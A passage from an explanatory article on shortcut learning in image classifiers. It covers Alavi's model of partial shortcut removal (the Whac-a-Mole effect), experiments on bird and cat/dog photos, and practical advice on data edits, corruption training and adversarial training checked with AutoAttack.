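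The attack results for the event-camera student are weak evidence of robustness. Kihara and colleagues used an attack with ten steps and one random start rather than AutoAttack, and left out budgets above 1/255 because the networks' accuracy collapsed there. When they retrained both networks with a stronger standard recipe, the student's advantage under attack disappeared. Average accuracy at three budgets up to 1/255 was 16.3% for the student and 16.7% for the ordinary network. The student was still 1.8 points ahead on recoloured pictures.

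Reliance on edges also created new weaknesses. The student did better than the ordinary network under JPEG compression and fog, but no better or worse under the benchmark's noise. It lost its advantage when heavy pixelation broke up the edges. Shuffling pieces of the picture hurt its performance more than the ordinary network's, as expected if it relied more on how the pieces fit together.

### Removing only some of the shortcuts

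Pictures often contain several shortcuts, and a remedy may remove only one. Alavi studied this case with the linear model described earlier, which adds up the strengths of the competing cues. If a cue agrees with the label in a share *u* of the training pictures, its strength after ordinary training is

$$s = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

In one of Alavi's examples, the intended cue agrees with the label 80% of the time, and three shortcuts agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Suppose the intended cue is shape and the shortcuts are background, colour and a watermark. The strengths of the four cues, in that order, are 1.39, 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. Randomising the background in every training picture reduces the background's strength to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

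The table gives the total when shape points to the true class. A negative total means a wrong answer. For example, when only the colour is misleading, the total before any removal is 1.39 + 2.94 − 1.99 + 0.41 = 2.74, allowing for rounding.

| Misleading cues in the picture | Nothing removed | Background removed | Background and colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.84 | 3.78 | 1.79 |
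| Colour | 2.74 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| Colour and watermark | 1.93 | −1.01 | 0.98 |
| All three | −3.96 | −1.01 | 0.98 |

Removing the background shortcut makes the network misclassify pictures with a misleading colour, because the background had outweighed the colour. Earlier work called this problem the Whac-a-Mole effect and described it as increased reliance on the remaining shortcut. In Alavi's model, colour is as strong as before but makes up a larger share of the decision.

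Alavi proved that removing another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of misleading cues, although it can lower accuracy on other combinations. It isn't always necessary to remove every shortcut, because the network classifies all the combinations correctly once the intended cue is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined. In this example, the watermark can stay because the intended cue has a strength of 1.39 and the watermark only 0.41.

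The same pattern appeared in bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy on pictures where only the background was misleading, from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst combination still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after removing the background shortcut, to 85.8% after removing the watermark shortcut, and to 98.2% after removing both.

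The losses were larger when the intended cue was weak. In another test, a ResNet-18 classified small pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts, including a colour tint. It scored 99.2% on ordinary test pictures and 0% on the worst combination of shortcuts. When Alavi removed a shortcut that pointed to the right class while another still pointed to the wrong one, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Removing all four raised accuracy on the worst combination to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

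These experiments changed cues that Alavi had identified or added, so they show how to correct a classifier's reliance on a known shortcut. They don't show how to stop an attacker who can change every pixel, because they did not include imperceptible attacks.

### Choosing a remedy

The best way to choose a remedy is to look at which pictures fool the classifier. Collecting more images like those already in the training set is worthwhile when the classifier makes mistakes on ordinary new pictures, or when adversarial training works well on the training pictures but poorly on new ones. Before collecting them, a developer can train on a quarter, half and all of the existing images and measure accuracy each time on a separate set of the pictures that cause trouble. If accuracy stops rising as the training set grows, more images of the same kind are unlikely to help. If the developer does collect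 more, the remedy has failed if accuracy improves on ordinary pictures but not on the separate set.

If a classifier's errors follow a particular cue, as when it gives recoloured objects the class that usually has the new colour, the training set needs pictures in which that cue does not predict the label. Developers can collect such pictures or edit existing ones. In Alavi's simulations, editing only half the training pictures left the network partly reliant on the shortcut, so it is safer to edit them all.

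Someone should also inspect a sample of the edits. In the bird experiment, accuracy on the worst combination dropped from 93.4% to 63.4% when edits covered only the background and 5% of them put in the wrong kind of bird. Automatic edits can also fail to change the cue. When Alavi used an image generator on several datasets, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

A developer can check whether training has removed a shortcut by changing the cue in new test pictures and comparing the effect with that of a similar but harmless edit, such as replacing one forest with another. If changing the cue still has a clearly larger effect, the training has failed to remove the shortcut. On the standard bird dataset, swapping land and water backgrounds changed 13.1% of an ordinary network's answers and 1.5% after training on edited pictures.

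Comparing class scores is a better way to detect shortcuts than counting changed answers. In a test with eight shortcuts, changing one rarely altered the answer because the others outweighed it, and counting changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring accuracy for each combination of misleading cues is also necessary, because a drop for any combination can reveal a remaining shortcut.

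The equivalent remedy for noise, fog or blur is to train on a wide range of damaged pictures. Testing the network on a type of damage left out of training shows whether it has learned more than how to handle the types it was trained on.

Adversarial training is the right choice when someone may calculate changes to a picture to fool the classifier. The developer should set the maximum size of the changes used in training to match what an attacker could do, and accept some loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. The developer should then test the network with AutoAttack at the same maximum size, on pictures kept out of training. If accuracy is far lower under AutoAttack than under the attack used in training, the training attack was too weak. The developer should also test the network separately on recoloured pictures, because adversarial training can make errors on them more common.
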